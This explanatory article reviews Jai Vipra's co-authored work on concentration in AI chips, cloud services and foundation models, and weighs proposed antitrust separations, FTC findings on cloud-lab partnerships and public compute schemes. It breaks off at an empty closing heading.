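# Jai Vipra on antitrust, concentrated AI compute and public alternatives

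## What does Jai Vipra say is concentrated in AI, and why does she expect it?

Jai Vipra is an AI policy researcher who studies compute, the computing power behind AI models, including the chips, software and data centres that supply it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips at once, and only a handful of companies design, manufacture or rent out such chips. Since 2023 Vipra has written about why the supply of compute is so concentrated, whether the market for AI models will become equally concentrated, and what governments can do about it. Nearly all of this work is co-authored.

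She started out in Indian policy institutes. INET's *Jai Vipra*, a profile by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, names the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy, IT for Change and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy. She later worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, and at the AI Now Institute, a New York institute that studies the power of technology companies. She is now a doctoral researcher in science and technology studies at Cornell University, where, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, her subject is semiconductor supply chains. Her main documents on compute and market power are these:

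- A comment submission on computational power and AI, with Sarah Myers West, which the AI Now Institute dates to 22 June 2023.
- Vipra and Korinek (2023), *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a Brookings Institution working paper of September 2023. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia.
- Vipra and Myers West, *Computational Power and AI*, a guide to the compute industry that AI Now published on 27 September 2023.
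- Vipra, *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, an essay of May 2024 and the only work here that she wrote alone.
- Davies and Vipra (2024), *Mapping global approaches to public compute*, a briefing of 4 November 2024 for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, with Matt Davies.
- Korinek and Vipra (2024), *Concentrating Intelligence*, a thorough revision of the Brookings paper, which appeared as a working paper in November 2024 and in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2025.
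- Davies and Vipra (2025), *Computing Commons*, the full report on publicly funded compute, of 7 February 2025.

### The compute stack

Large AI models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for computer graphics that do many similar calculations at once. In 2023 Vipra and Myers West named Nvidia, AMD and Intel as the three designers of state-of-the-art GPUs, and said AMD and Intel were at least a year behind Nvidia.

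Part of Nvidia's lead comes from software. Programmers control its chips through CUDA, a proprietary system, and have built a large collection of tools around it. A team that moves to AMD's chips gives up those tools and has to learn less familiar ones. Vipra and Myers West saw challengers to CUDA, including PyTorch, a programming framework Meta developed that works on many kinds of chip. But they expected switching to remain at least moderately costly even once comparable software existed.

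Nvidia designs chips but relies on other companies to make them, mainly the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). By the same account, TSMC took roughly 70 to 80 percent of the revenue from the most advanced chips in 2023. It made AMD's high-end chips and was the only manufacturer of the H100, then the Nvidia chip that AI labs most wanted. New designers trying to loosen Nvidia's hold would therefore still need manufacturing capacity at TSMC. A second manufacturer would be slow to appear. Vipra and Myers West cite estimates that a chip factory cost about $7 billion in 2017 and more than $20 billion by 2023, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips. They also cite figures that point towards fewer firms, with the cost of designing chips growing 24 percent a year and the cost of making them 11 percent, against 7 percent for the semiconductor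 market as a whole. If those rates continued for long enough, they note, even a monopolist might fail to recover its costs.

The last layer is data centres and the cloud providers that rent them out. Of the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, perhaps 325 to 1,400 could host an AI supercomputer. In the first quarter of 2023, Amazon held 32 percent of the cloud market, Microsoft 23 percent and Google 10 percent.

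Companies at one bottleneck do not always welcome the power of companies at another. Nvidia depends on the big cloud providers as customers, but they also design their own chips. So Nvidia gave smaller providers early access to its H100 chip. One of them was CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining business, in which Nvidia also invested $100 million. CoreWeave then borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. Vipra and Myers West read this as Nvidia's attempt to bring competition into the cloud market. It did create a new competitor, but one that relied on Nvidia for its chips.

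Korinek and Vipra quote a February 2024 estimate by the bank Wells Fargo that Nvidia controlled 98 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs. ProMarket, a competition-policy publication at the University of Chicago, cites a 2025 study by the Competition Commission of India that put Nvidia's share of GPUs in that country at 88 percent. These estimates cover different markets, so they do not show a decline. Both figures are now dated, and both leave out chips that are not GPUs, such as the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for itself and that Anthropic was already using in 2023. Nvidia's share of all AI chips must therefore be smaller than its share of GPUs.

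The three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, took a combined 67 percent of cloud spending in the second quarter of 2026, up from 65 percent in early 2023, according to *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026), an article in the trade publication CRN. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) puts Microsoft's share at 20 percent, which leaves 47 percent for Amazon and Google together. For the third quarter, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) puts Amazon's cloud revenue at $46 billion in a market of $168 billion, or roughly 27 percent.

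Vipra and Myers West attribute this structure only partly to high costs. They also draw on computer scientist Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a line of research wins because it suits the available hardware. Very large models suit the data centres that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have already paid for, so these companies have good reason to favour methods that need a great deal of compute. If that is right, the dominant firms are partly responsible for the demand for scale, and researchers might have found methods that need less compute under other incentives. Vipra and Myers West offer more evidence that the incentive exists than that it has shaped research. They also accept that larger models performed better, which would have drawn developers towards scale in any case.

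### From high training costs to a few large firms

A concentrated chip industry could still supply a competitive market in AI models if it sold to everyone on similar terms. In her papers with Korinek, Vipra argues that the market for models will also become concentrated. The papers deal with foundation models, which a developer trains once at high cost and then adapts to many uses.

Before a model earns anything, its developer has to pay for compute, data and staff. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Answering one more question with the finished model costs very little. They make this argument in words, but it has a standard form. If training costs F, customers use the model q times, and each use costs c, then

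average cost per use = F/q + c

The table takes a training cost of $1 billion and a running cost of 1 cent per use. Both are round numbers for illustration.

| Uses (q) | Training cost per use (F/q) | Running cost per use (c) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10 cents | 1 cent | 11 cents |
| 100 billion | 1 cent | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 cent | 1 cent | 1.1 cents |

A firm with 100 billion uses can charge 3 cents and make a profit, while a newcomer with 10 billion uses loses 8 cents on each one at that price. To survive, the newcomer has to grow quickly or find investors who will cover years of losses. Duplicate training also raises the total cost to society. One firm can serve 100 billion uses for $2 billion, but two firms that each train their own model and split the customers spend $3 billion. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve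 it more cheaply than two or more could, and Vipra and Korinek saw a tendency toward natural monopoly in the most capable models. They add that even an efficient single producer would gain substantial market power.

The argument is weaker when a market is large relative to the cost of training, because a larger firm then has little cost advantage. In the last row of the table, at a trillion uses, two firms with half the market each would have average costs of 1.2 cents per use, compared with 1.1 cents for a single firm. Heavy use also makes running costs a larger share of the total, and Vipra and Myers West point out that running a popular model can cost more in total than training it.

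But the cost of training keeps rising. Suppose competition holds the price at 3 cents. Each use then leaves 2 cents towards training, so 100 billion uses raise $2 billion. That would pay for two models that cost $1 billion each to train, but not for one that costs $3 billion. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems roughly tripled every year. They argue that in a market of fixed size, the number of developers that can survive shrinks fast. But the market is also growing, and they say they do not know whether investment or expected profits will grow faster.

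Economies of scope add to a large developer's advantage. A single model can plan a holiday and find errors in computer code, so the developer can spread the cost of training it over many industries. Adapting the model to a new field costs extra, but far less than training another from scratch. Vipra and Korinek acknowledge that companies that already hold the data needed for a specialised model are harder to displace than the models' versatility might suggest. A hospital, for example, has treatment records that a developer would have to buy to build a specialised medical model.

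Shortages of data and skilled staff also make it harder for new companies to enter. Developers were using up the supply of good public text, which gave an advantage to companies that held private emails, documents and videos. A developer can generate artificial training data instead, but that takes more compute, which is also scarce. Staff with experience of frontier models were few and took years to train. A newcomer usually had to hire them away from the leaders at a premium, and the best of them wanted to work at companies that had the compute.

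Vipra and Korinek dispute a well-known claim from a Google engineer's memo, leaked in May 2023, that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage because small open models could learn from the outputs of large ones. They cite later research that found such imitators copied the style of the larger models without matching their range of abilities. This answers the claim about cheap imitation, but it does not rule out that a well-funded rival could train a comparable model from scratch. Vipra and Korinek themselves write that compute costs at the level of performance of the day were "not high enough to deter entry for long". In their view, the serious barrier would come with larger and more capable models.

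### How the forecast changed

In September 2023 Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI as the clear market leader, but rivals caught up. By November 2024, they reported, 16 labs had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard where people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them. The top models were also close to one another. OpenAI's best model had about a 55 percent chance of beating Google's on a given request, and about a 58 percent chance of beating the fourth-placed model, from Anthropic. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought prices barely covered running costs, which would leave little to pay back the cost of training.

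Korinek and Vipra open the new version by saying how much had changed, and they describe competition as "fierce". If it stayed that way, they write, there would be little reason to worry about concentration among models. They now feared market tipping, in which a market with several competitors shifts to one or a few dominant firms. Their precedent is the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, hoping to become the survivor. When the losses became too great, most gave up, and the few that remained began to earn monopoly profits. On this account, a crowded and unprofitable market can still become concentrated later, and may even be an early stage of concentration.

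The comparison with platform markets holds only in part. Korinek and Vipra list four forces that tipped those markets: economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback and user inertia. Scale and inertia also apply to AI models. Network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people join, are much weaker because one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. User data helps developers improve their models, but it is not the main source of quality. Korinek and Vipra also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that lagging firms can gain more than leaders from extra data when its returns diminish quickly.

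They add one force that platforms lacked. A lab with better models can use them to write code and do research, and so build the next model sooner than its rivals. If progress does not become harder too quickly, a small lead could widen until nobody else can compete. This is the most distinctive part of the 2024 argument, and it had the least evidence behind it at the time. Their example is Google's announcement that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. That is evidence that Google was using the tools, but competing labs had similar ones, and a lead widens only if one lab's tools are much better.

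The revision changed the timing of the forecast more than its logic. In 2023, Korinek and Vipra were describing a market in which one company already led. The abstract of *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), in *Economic Policy*, still refers to a possible tendency towards "natural monopolies in the future". The later claim is more cautious but also harder to test, because the 2024 version gives no date by which the market should have tipped.

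### The layers in late 2026

No single company had taken over the market for models by the end of 2026, so the natural monopoly has not emerged. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the top three in November 2026, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, follow some months behind. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. Vipra and Korinek also made a looser prediction in the 2023 paper, that a small number of leaders would have intense competition behind them, and that is close to what happened. Rankings of released models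 don't show whether one lab is pulling ahead with models that it keeps to itself, which is where the feedback from better research tools would first appear.

Chips fit the picture of concentration much better. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Data centres accounted for about 93 percent of the revenue. These figures don't show Nvidia's market share, and a general shortage would raise profits even in an industry with several strong suppliers. Chips were still scarce in May, according to CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. But a company that keeps 56 percent of its revenue as profit is under little pressure to lower its prices. Korinek and Vipra had thought that high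 returns and government subsidies might draw in new capacity and diversify supply. Two years later, Nvidia's sales had still doubled despite any new capacity.

The cloud layer has stayed concentrated, though the market shares of the companies in it have shifted. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports, from Synergy Research Group figures, that Google's share in the third quarter of 2026 was three percentage points higher than a year earlier and Amazon's was three points lower. Anthropic and SpaceX entered the ten largest providers for the first time. Anthropic's entry is hard to classify on these papers' terms because it adds a competitor to the cloud market but also puts a leading model developer into the business of selling infrastructure. Korinek and Vipra had treated that combination of layers as a risk to competition when large technology companies did the combining.

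## What does she want antitrust authorities to do about cloud companies and AI labs?

Training a leading AI model takes more compute than most labs can afford, so labs have turned to cloud providers that also sell their own AI models. In their guide to the compute industry, Vipra and Myers West describe the resulting partnerships, in which a provider gives a lab money or discounted compute, sometimes before the lab has launched a product, in return for equity, exclusivity or resale rights.

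Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was the most extensive. In 2023 Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for training and running models. Microsoft had built its first AI supercomputers for OpenAI alone and held exclusive rights to resell OpenAI's models to cloud customers. Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic for a 10 percent stake and was the company's preferred cloud provider, at least until Amazon took a minority stake in Anthropic worth up to $4 billion in September 2023. Amazon also offered Anthropic's models on Bedrock, a marketplace for models from several developers, including Amazon itself.

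These sums had grown by the time the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, studied three of the partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report of January 2025, lists the publicly reported totals:

| Partnership | Invested in the lab | Lab's promised spending on the provider's cloud |
|---|---|---|
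| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money therefore returns to the investor as cloud revenue. On these figures, Anthropic had promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested in Anthropic. One provider also noted internally that it could resell the data-centre capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. That makes the investment safer for a cloud provider than for an ordinary investor.

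### The alleged harms and the evidence for them

In June 2023, Vipra and Myers West told the FTC in *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers* that cloud providers had an incentive to reserve scarce chips for their own models or those of companies they had invested in. They had good evidence that chips were scarce, since Microsoft was reportedly rationing AI hardware among its own teams, but less evidence that any provider had acted on the incentive.

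FTC staff could look further because the agency had ordered five companies to hand over internal documents. One provider wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. A provider also complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its chips, and that this encouraged hoarding. So start-ups did go short while large customers were better supplied. But a provider that simply preferred big, long-term contracts would have behaved the same way, and the FTC staff did not know whether the shortage had eased since.

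The evidence of lock-in is stronger. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later. Amazon's Trainium chips are available only in Amazon's cloud, so a lab that writes software for them has to change chips if it leaves that cloud. Vipra and Myers West found that some AI companies avoided cloud providers' own chips for this reason. Some start-ups chose Oracle, a smaller cloud provider, because it did not compete with them, although Oracle had reportedly considered building its own language model.

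The third alleged harm is self-preference, in which a company that runs a marketplace gives its own products better prices or more prominent placement there. Vipra and Myers West compare Bedrock with app stores, which have drawn similar complaints. The FTC staff found that at least one provider tracked how often customers used its own models compared with other developers' models, and used that information to make business decisions. The information gave the provider an advantage, but the finding does not show that it treated its rivals' models unfairly.

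The staff report also documents how much a provider learns about its partner, a problem Vipra and Myers West had barely discussed in 2023. One provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Another document describes a partnership as a "bridge" until the provider's own model became competitive. These findings support the case for keeping cloud companies out of model development, because a supplier that competes with its customer has an incentive to use what it learns about that customer.

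### Three separations

Vipra and Myers West list seven antitrust measures in the guide. Three are structural separations, which bar a firm from operating at two specified layers of a market at once. Separation removes a company's reason to favour itself, whereas an ordinary conduct rule forbids the favouritism and relies on a regulator to catch it.

The first proposal is to separate cloud services from chip design. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all designed AI chips, partly to depend less on Nvidia. A provider with its own chips gains when customers write software that runs well only on those chips, because switching providers then becomes expensive. A cloud company with no chip business would lose that incentive to lock customers in. The rule would also affect Nvidia, which had started to lease servers inside the data centres of Microsoft, Google and Oracle and rent them out to AI developers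 at a premium.

This proposal could strengthen Nvidia, the most dominant company in the industry. Cloud providers' own chips are among the few alternatives to Nvidia's, and a provider that had to stop designing them would have to buy more from Nvidia. The effect would depend on how an authority carried out the separation. If Google had to sell its chip division, the new company could offer chips to every cloud provider, and Nvidia might face a stronger competitor. But that company would lose its guaranteed customer, and few firms can afford to develop advanced chips without one. Vipra and Myers West do not specify which form of separation they mean or discuss the effect on Nvidia.

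The second proposal is to separate chip hardware from chip software, or to require the two to work with other companies' products. Its main target is CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Nvidia earns its money from chips, so it has little reason to make CUDA work well on competitors' chips. An independent owner of CUDA would want as many users as possible, so it would have good reason to support AMD's chips too. In their FTC comment, Vipra and Myers West raise the same concern about TensorFlow, a Google programming framework that works best with Google's chips.

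The drawback is that software often performs better when its developers design it for one chip. Vipra and Myers West acknowledge this in the guide, noting that PyTorch runs on many kinds of hardware but is not optimised for any of them. They also offer a milder alternative, an interoperability rule. Nvidia could keep CUDA and continue to tune it for its own chips, but would have to let CUDA programs run on other companies' chips too. It would still have some incentive to make them run badly there, so a regulator would have to keep checking.

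The third proposal, to separate cloud services from model development, would change the industry most. Suppose a cloud provider can earn $10 million by renting chips to an independent lab, but the lab would use them to take $15 million of profit from the provider's own models. The provider would be $5 million worse off if it rented the chips, so it has a reason to refuse. A cloud company that sold no models would have no such losses and would have a reason to rent them.

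These numbers are made up, but the argument depends on whether the rival lab can rent similar chips elsewhere. If it can, the provider loses $10 million by refusing and protects nothing. The argument also depends on the size of the provider's stake. A company that owns a quarter of a lab bears only a quarter of its losses, or $3.75 million in this example, and would still gain by renting to the lab's rival. Google owns DeepMind outright, so it has a stronger reason to refuse than a minority investor does. Revenue sharing and resale rights reduce the difference, because they give an investor more to lose when its partner loses customers. Vipra and Myers West treat exclusive agreements, like ownership, as a form of vertical integration, but they do not say how large a stake or how restrictive a contract would have to be to fall under the ban.

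It is also unclear who would fund the labs. Vipra and Myers West say that OpenAI accepted Microsoft's investment and DeepMind accepted Google's takeover mainly because of the cost of compute. The FTC staff found that cloud providers were by far the largest source of money and compute for the labs it studied. A separated cloud company could still sell compute to a lab, but the lab would have to find the money elsewhere. If labs couldn't find it, separation would leave fewer independent labs, the opposite of what Vipra and Myers West want.

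Integration can also lower costs. Korinek and Vipra point out that when two companies each add a profit margin, customers pay both, whereas a single company has reason to charge only one. They also mention the hold-up problem, in which a provider builds a data centre around one lab's needs and the lab then demands a lower price. Common ownership removes that risk. In the FTC staff report, one participant in a partnership estimated that designing chips with a lab had given the provider more performance for its money. Vipra and Myers West do not weigh such benefits in either the guide or the FTC comment, and this is the largest gap in their case for separation.

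Some critics doubt that the cloud market needs any such remedy. The International Center for Law and Economics, a US research group often critical of antitrust intervention, argues that cloud providers compete hard and that their prices have fallen. Vipra's documents don't reply directly. The closest they come is the guide's observation that cloud providers offer AI labs deep discounts to increase their own market share. A low price can therefore be part of a strategy to tie in customers, and it is little evidence of how easily they could leave later. But if prices fall over many years for everyone, including small customers without special deals, that is real evidence against the view that providers exploit their position, and market share alone can't refute that evidence.

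### What she and Myers West asked of the FTC

Vipra and Myers West were more cautious in the FTC comment than in the guide, which appeared three months later. They asked the agency to "explore structural interventions" aimed at the largest cloud companies and their commercial AI models. They expected separation to end self-preference and the incentive to bundle products, slow the rush to release AI systems, and make it clearer who is responsible for them. They tied these interventions to potentially unlawful conduct, while in the guide they present separation as a general regulatory approach. An authority that breaks up a company for violating the law has to prove the violation, but a general ban on operating at two layers needs its own legal basis, which they do not name.

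They also asked the FTC to enforce existing antitrust law and gave examples of conduct that might violate it:

- Microsoft had introduced high fees for search engines that used its Bing search results and also developed their own alternatives to ChatGPT.
- Nvidia had given its newest chips first to cloud companies that did not design competing chips.
- ChatGPT had slowed down, possibly because Azure was short of capacity, which they suggested could count as a reduction in product quality.

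The Bing example is the strongest, because the fee falls on customers who compete with Microsoft. The ChatGPT example is weak, because a shortage can slow a service without any company abusing its power. The Nvidia example is difficult, because the same policy helped CoreWeave enter the cloud market. An authority would have to decide whether that gain outweighed the protection of Nvidia's position in chips.

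Finally, they asked the FTC to clarify whether cloud providers may lawfully train AI models on their customers' data. Such training could become a competition issue as well as a privacy one, because a provider with millions of business customers holds data that no new lab can obtain.

### The other four measures

The remaining measures in the guide would apply even if companies stayed integrated. One is a nondiscrimination obligation, which would require compute companies that control key points in the supply chain to serve all customers on equal terms. A provider could not charge its partner's competitors more for the same service. The obligation is harder to apply when chips are scarce, because equal terms do not determine who gets them first. It is also hard to apply to discounts. FTC staff found that some labs received much larger discounts from their partners than certain publicly advertised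 ones, but did not study what other large customers had negotiated privately. In September 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University built on the guide in their own proposal for regulating cloud companies.

Vipra and Myers West want authorities to step in before a merger closes. Their model is how regulators handled Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, a British company whose designs many processor makers use. The FTC sued to stop the deal because it feared, among other things, that Nvidia would restrict its rivals' access to Arm's technology. The companies abandoned the deal in February 2022.

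Partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs are harder to challenge because no company buys another outright. In their FTC comment, Vipra and Myers West suggested that Microsoft may have structured its OpenAI deal to avoid the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to notify the US government of large mergers in advance, though they did not establish that this was the motive. Later deals make the general concern more convincing. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up, and paid it $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra call this and similar deals by Amazon and Google "acquisitions-by-proxy". They suggest stronger powers to stop acquisitions in advance, partly because authorities can undo a merger later but can't take back trade secrets the companies have already shared.

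The guide's last two measures deal with companies' day-to-day behaviour. Vipra and Myers West want authorities to act quickly against anticompetitive conduct, for instance by banning restrictive licences and the default bundling of chips with software. They also want to apply the rules for online marketplaces to compute. Their main example is Amazon's Bedrock, because Amazon can use its strength in cloud services to win customers for AI models. The rules would require Amazon to treat other developers on Bedrock fairly, but it could still sell its own models there.

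### Milder remedies in the papers with Korinek

To keep the market from tipping, Korinek and Vipra discuss data sharing, common technical standards that make it easier for businesses to switch models, and mandatory disclosure of some research results. They do not propose structural separation, but suggest that authorities could require labs and cloud companies to keep certain data separate. A company could then own both a cloud business and a lab, but could not use data from one to benefit the other. This would address part of the information problem the FTC staff later documented, at a lower cost than a break-up, though regulators would have to monitor the company internally.

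Vipra and Myers West would apply nondiscrimination rules to firms that supply compute, while Korinek and Vipra would apply them to developers of foundation models, comparing these developers to electricity companies. As an example of discrimination, they cite OpenAI's decision to give a few businesses, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which put those businesses at an advantage over their competitors. The European Union's Digital Markets Act could impose similar rules on large AI companies, but only after a company has met the Act's criteria for three years, and Korinek and Vipra doubt that this is fast enough for AI.

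Vipra wrote the two documents with different people and for different readers, so these differences don't show that she changed her mind. But her concerns about vertical integration can support remedies much less drastic than separation, so someone who accepts the guide's diagnosis could still reasonably prefer the paper's remedies.

### What regulators found and how the OpenAI deal changed

Regulators shared much of her view of the problem. By September 2023, authorities in the United States, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea had all examined competition in cloud services. In July 2024, US, British and EU authorities issued a joint statement raising concerns about control of AI inputs and about partnerships between companies.

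They have been much less willing to act against the partnerships themselves. The FTC staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law, and said that analysing the effects on competition would need evidence from other companies. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, went further in an FTC press release, saying the report showed how partnerships by big technology firms can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Ferguson voted to publish the report, but his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) told readers to skip the section on possible harms, or to read it with great scepticism. He argued that a one-year study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions.

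Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days later. He supports some intervention, and wrote in the same statement that the agency must make sure large technology companies do not control AI developers in order to weaken competition. The FTC also opened a broader antitrust investigation of Microsoft in late 2024 and continued it under him in 2025. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an article by the US law firm Troutman, called the staff report's significance uncertain under the new administration.

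The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, so EU merger rules did not apply. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reached a similar result in March 2025, finding that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but that this had not become control. Neither decision established that the partnership was harmless. They support the complaint that merger law, which depends on a change of control, can fail to cover a company that gains power through contracts and a minority stake.

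By then the partnership had begun to loosen. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined. Microsoft gave up that right too in October 2025. It received a stake of about 27 percent in the restructured OpenAI, which agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Less than a week later OpenAI announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

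OpenAI's move to other clouds answers only part of Korinek and Vipra's argument, though some observers think it removed the concern. It weakens their warning that Microsoft, once it had competing models of its own, could use its exclusive position to "strangle" OpenAI, because OpenAI renegotiated without any order from an antitrust authority. But Microsoft still had a large stake in OpenAI and a large contract with it, and so still had a reason to favour it over other labs. A start-up that needs a few hundred chips for a month also lacks the bargaining power OpenAI had from being able to offer a new supplier tens of billions of dollars in business, and it gains little when OpenAI divides its spending between Microsoft and Amazon. Vipra's main documents on the partnerships came out before these changes and so don't address them.

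## What can public compute do, and where does she see its limits?

A university department or a small start-up can't bargain with cloud providers the way OpenAI did. Governments can help such users directly through public compute schemes, which use public money to give particular groups access to compute. Davies and Vipra support these schemes in *Computing Commons*, but they warn that in a market with few suppliers, public compute can strengthen the companies that already dominate it.

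Davies and Vipra drew on desk research, two roundtables, and interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts in Canada, the EU, India, the UK and the US. Many of the interviewees they name help to run public supercomputers or work for the agencies that fund them. These people know how governments design compute schemes and what problems arise, but they are a weaker source on how the schemes affect the market. None of the 17 named interviewees works for a chip designer or a large cloud provider, and the roundtables included groups that already wanted stronger action against concentration, such as AI Now and the Open Markets Institute. Interviewees can point out a risk that public money will flow to dominant firms, but measuring that flow would require contracts, prices and usage records from many schemes, which Davies and Vipra do not present.

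### Four kinds of provision

Davies and Vipra divide public compute into four kinds:

| Kind | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | US Department of Energy supercomputers | One machine serves many sciences, from weather forecasting to COVID-19 research | A poor choice of hardware limits every user |
| AI-focused | Isambard-AI in Bristol | Users get GPUs and support suited to AI work | Governments have to guess future demand, and few companies can supply the chips |
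| Decentralised | China's city-owned data centres | Governments can use it to shape the market and support domestic suppliers | Nobody knows whether it works with very large national investments |
| Market-based | India's subsidies for renting GPUs | Users choose their own chips, and the state takes less risk | The money may simply subsidise dominant companies |

ARCHER2, a British national supercomputer in Edinburgh, illustrates the hardware problem. It has only central processing units, the general processors found in ordinary computers. These suit many scientific simulations but are slow at AI work, so some people now think the machine was the wrong choice.

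The categories also overlap. Davies and Vipra count the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot as AI-focused direct provision, although private donors supply much of its compute. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), a Vanderbilt University study, classifies the pilot as "outsourced provision", a label that better indicates who controls the resources.

According to the interviewees, most researchers and start-ups need small clusters of GPUs and help using them, not enormous machines. A scheme far too small to compete with OpenAI can therefore be valuable to them. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that leads NAIRR, gives examples in *NAIRR at 2 years*. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used the pilot to test whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code, and a team in San Diego used it to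 work on planning radiation treatment for cervical cancer. NSF chose these examples to show the pilot's success, and it does not compare the teams with similar ones that had no access. But they are plausible examples of useful work that a company might have little commercial reason to fund.

### How public money can reinforce private power

In their 2024 briefing, Davies and Vipra define value capture as the risk that public investment mainly benefits private interests. For example, a company could train a model on a public machine and keep all the income from the model, and governments seldom ask for equity or a share of profits in return for access.

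Public spending on compute can also enrich the dominant suppliers. A government that wants leading AI chips will often buy from Nvidia, and one that gives out cloud vouchers may end up paying Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Nvidia keeps 56 percent of its revenue as profit, so it would make about $56 million on a $100 million order for chips that its own dominance has made expensive.

Such purchases can also deepen dependence. A public cluster of Nvidia GPUs gives more people a reason to learn Nvidia's CUDA software, so they will want Nvidia chips again when the government replaces the cluster. Davies and Vipra add that many governments rely on hardware companies to train people in this software, a reliance that dominant companies could exploit.

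Their figures for the NAIRR pilot show how large the private share of a public scheme can be. The federal government put in $30 million and private contributors $80 million, so private contributors supplied

80 / (30 + 80) = about 73 percent

of the total. Microsoft, for example, offered $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. Donations like this make a small public budget go much further, but researchers can spend Azure credits only on Azure. A credit can also cost the provider much less than its face value, especially if the chips would otherwise stand idle. And donors can stop giving.

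NAIRR is better evidence of dependence than of value capture, because private companies donated resources to a public scheme. Value capture would become a problem if the donations ended and the government had to pay market prices to keep researchers on the same clouds.

Some interviewees also warned that governments weaken their bargaining power when they buy hardware only for AI. If Nvidia alone can meet a specification, it can ask a high price without fear of losing the order. A tender for a machine to run both weather simulations and AI models may attract more bidders, but that helps only if the other bidders' chips can do the AI work well enough. Davies and Vipra give no prices to show how much more governments pay under a narrow tender.

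### Conditions and competition measures

Davies and Vipra make five recommendations for avoiding value capture:

1. Governments should protect compute strategy from industry lobbying, for instance with independent advisory bodies and a waiting period before officials can work for the companies they dealt with.
2. They should use purchasing to bring in new suppliers, and could reserve part of a public facility for testing smaller firms' hardware.
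3. They should explore conditions for access. Users might have to publish their findings and share the models they train, but could still sell products based on them.
4. They should pay for technical help, training and data as well as chips, so that less experienced organisations can benefit.
5. They should consider competition measures alongside public compute.

The fifth matters most to Davies and Vipra's argument. A public cluster gives its users more compute, but it does not make CUDA work on AMD's chips or stop a cloud provider from favouring its own AI models. They therefore suggest that regulators could require fair access to CUDA, make compute platforms work together, and stop companies from tying hardware, software and cloud services together. They also raise the possibility of structural separation, but acknowledge that it would need careful design to preserve the legitimate benefits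 of integration. Vipra and Myers West did not weigh those benefits in 2023.

The other recommendations involve trade-offs. A facility that mixes many kinds of chips depends less on one supplier but is harder to run. Strict publication rules increase the public benefit of each project but may deter companies that would have done useful work. Davies and Vipra recognise both problems and leave each government to decide how to balance them.

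Staff at EPCC, the supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh, found that software dependencies often constrain a facility for longer than its choice of hardware. The US Department of Energy insisted on software that could run on different machines, which let it move smoothly from one generation of hardware to the next. A government can copy that policy without waiting for an antitrust case. However, the government would still need skilled programmers, whom interviewees described as scarce, and portable software may run more slowly than code written for one chip.

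Public data centres also add to the demand for electricity and water. Data centres used 21 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2023. Davies and Vipra want governments to require environmental commitments from suppliers and users. However, they wrongly treat Microsoft's yearly water use of 7.8 million cubic metres as similar to the volume of Loch Ness, which is about a thousand times larger.

### Countries that cannot build their own

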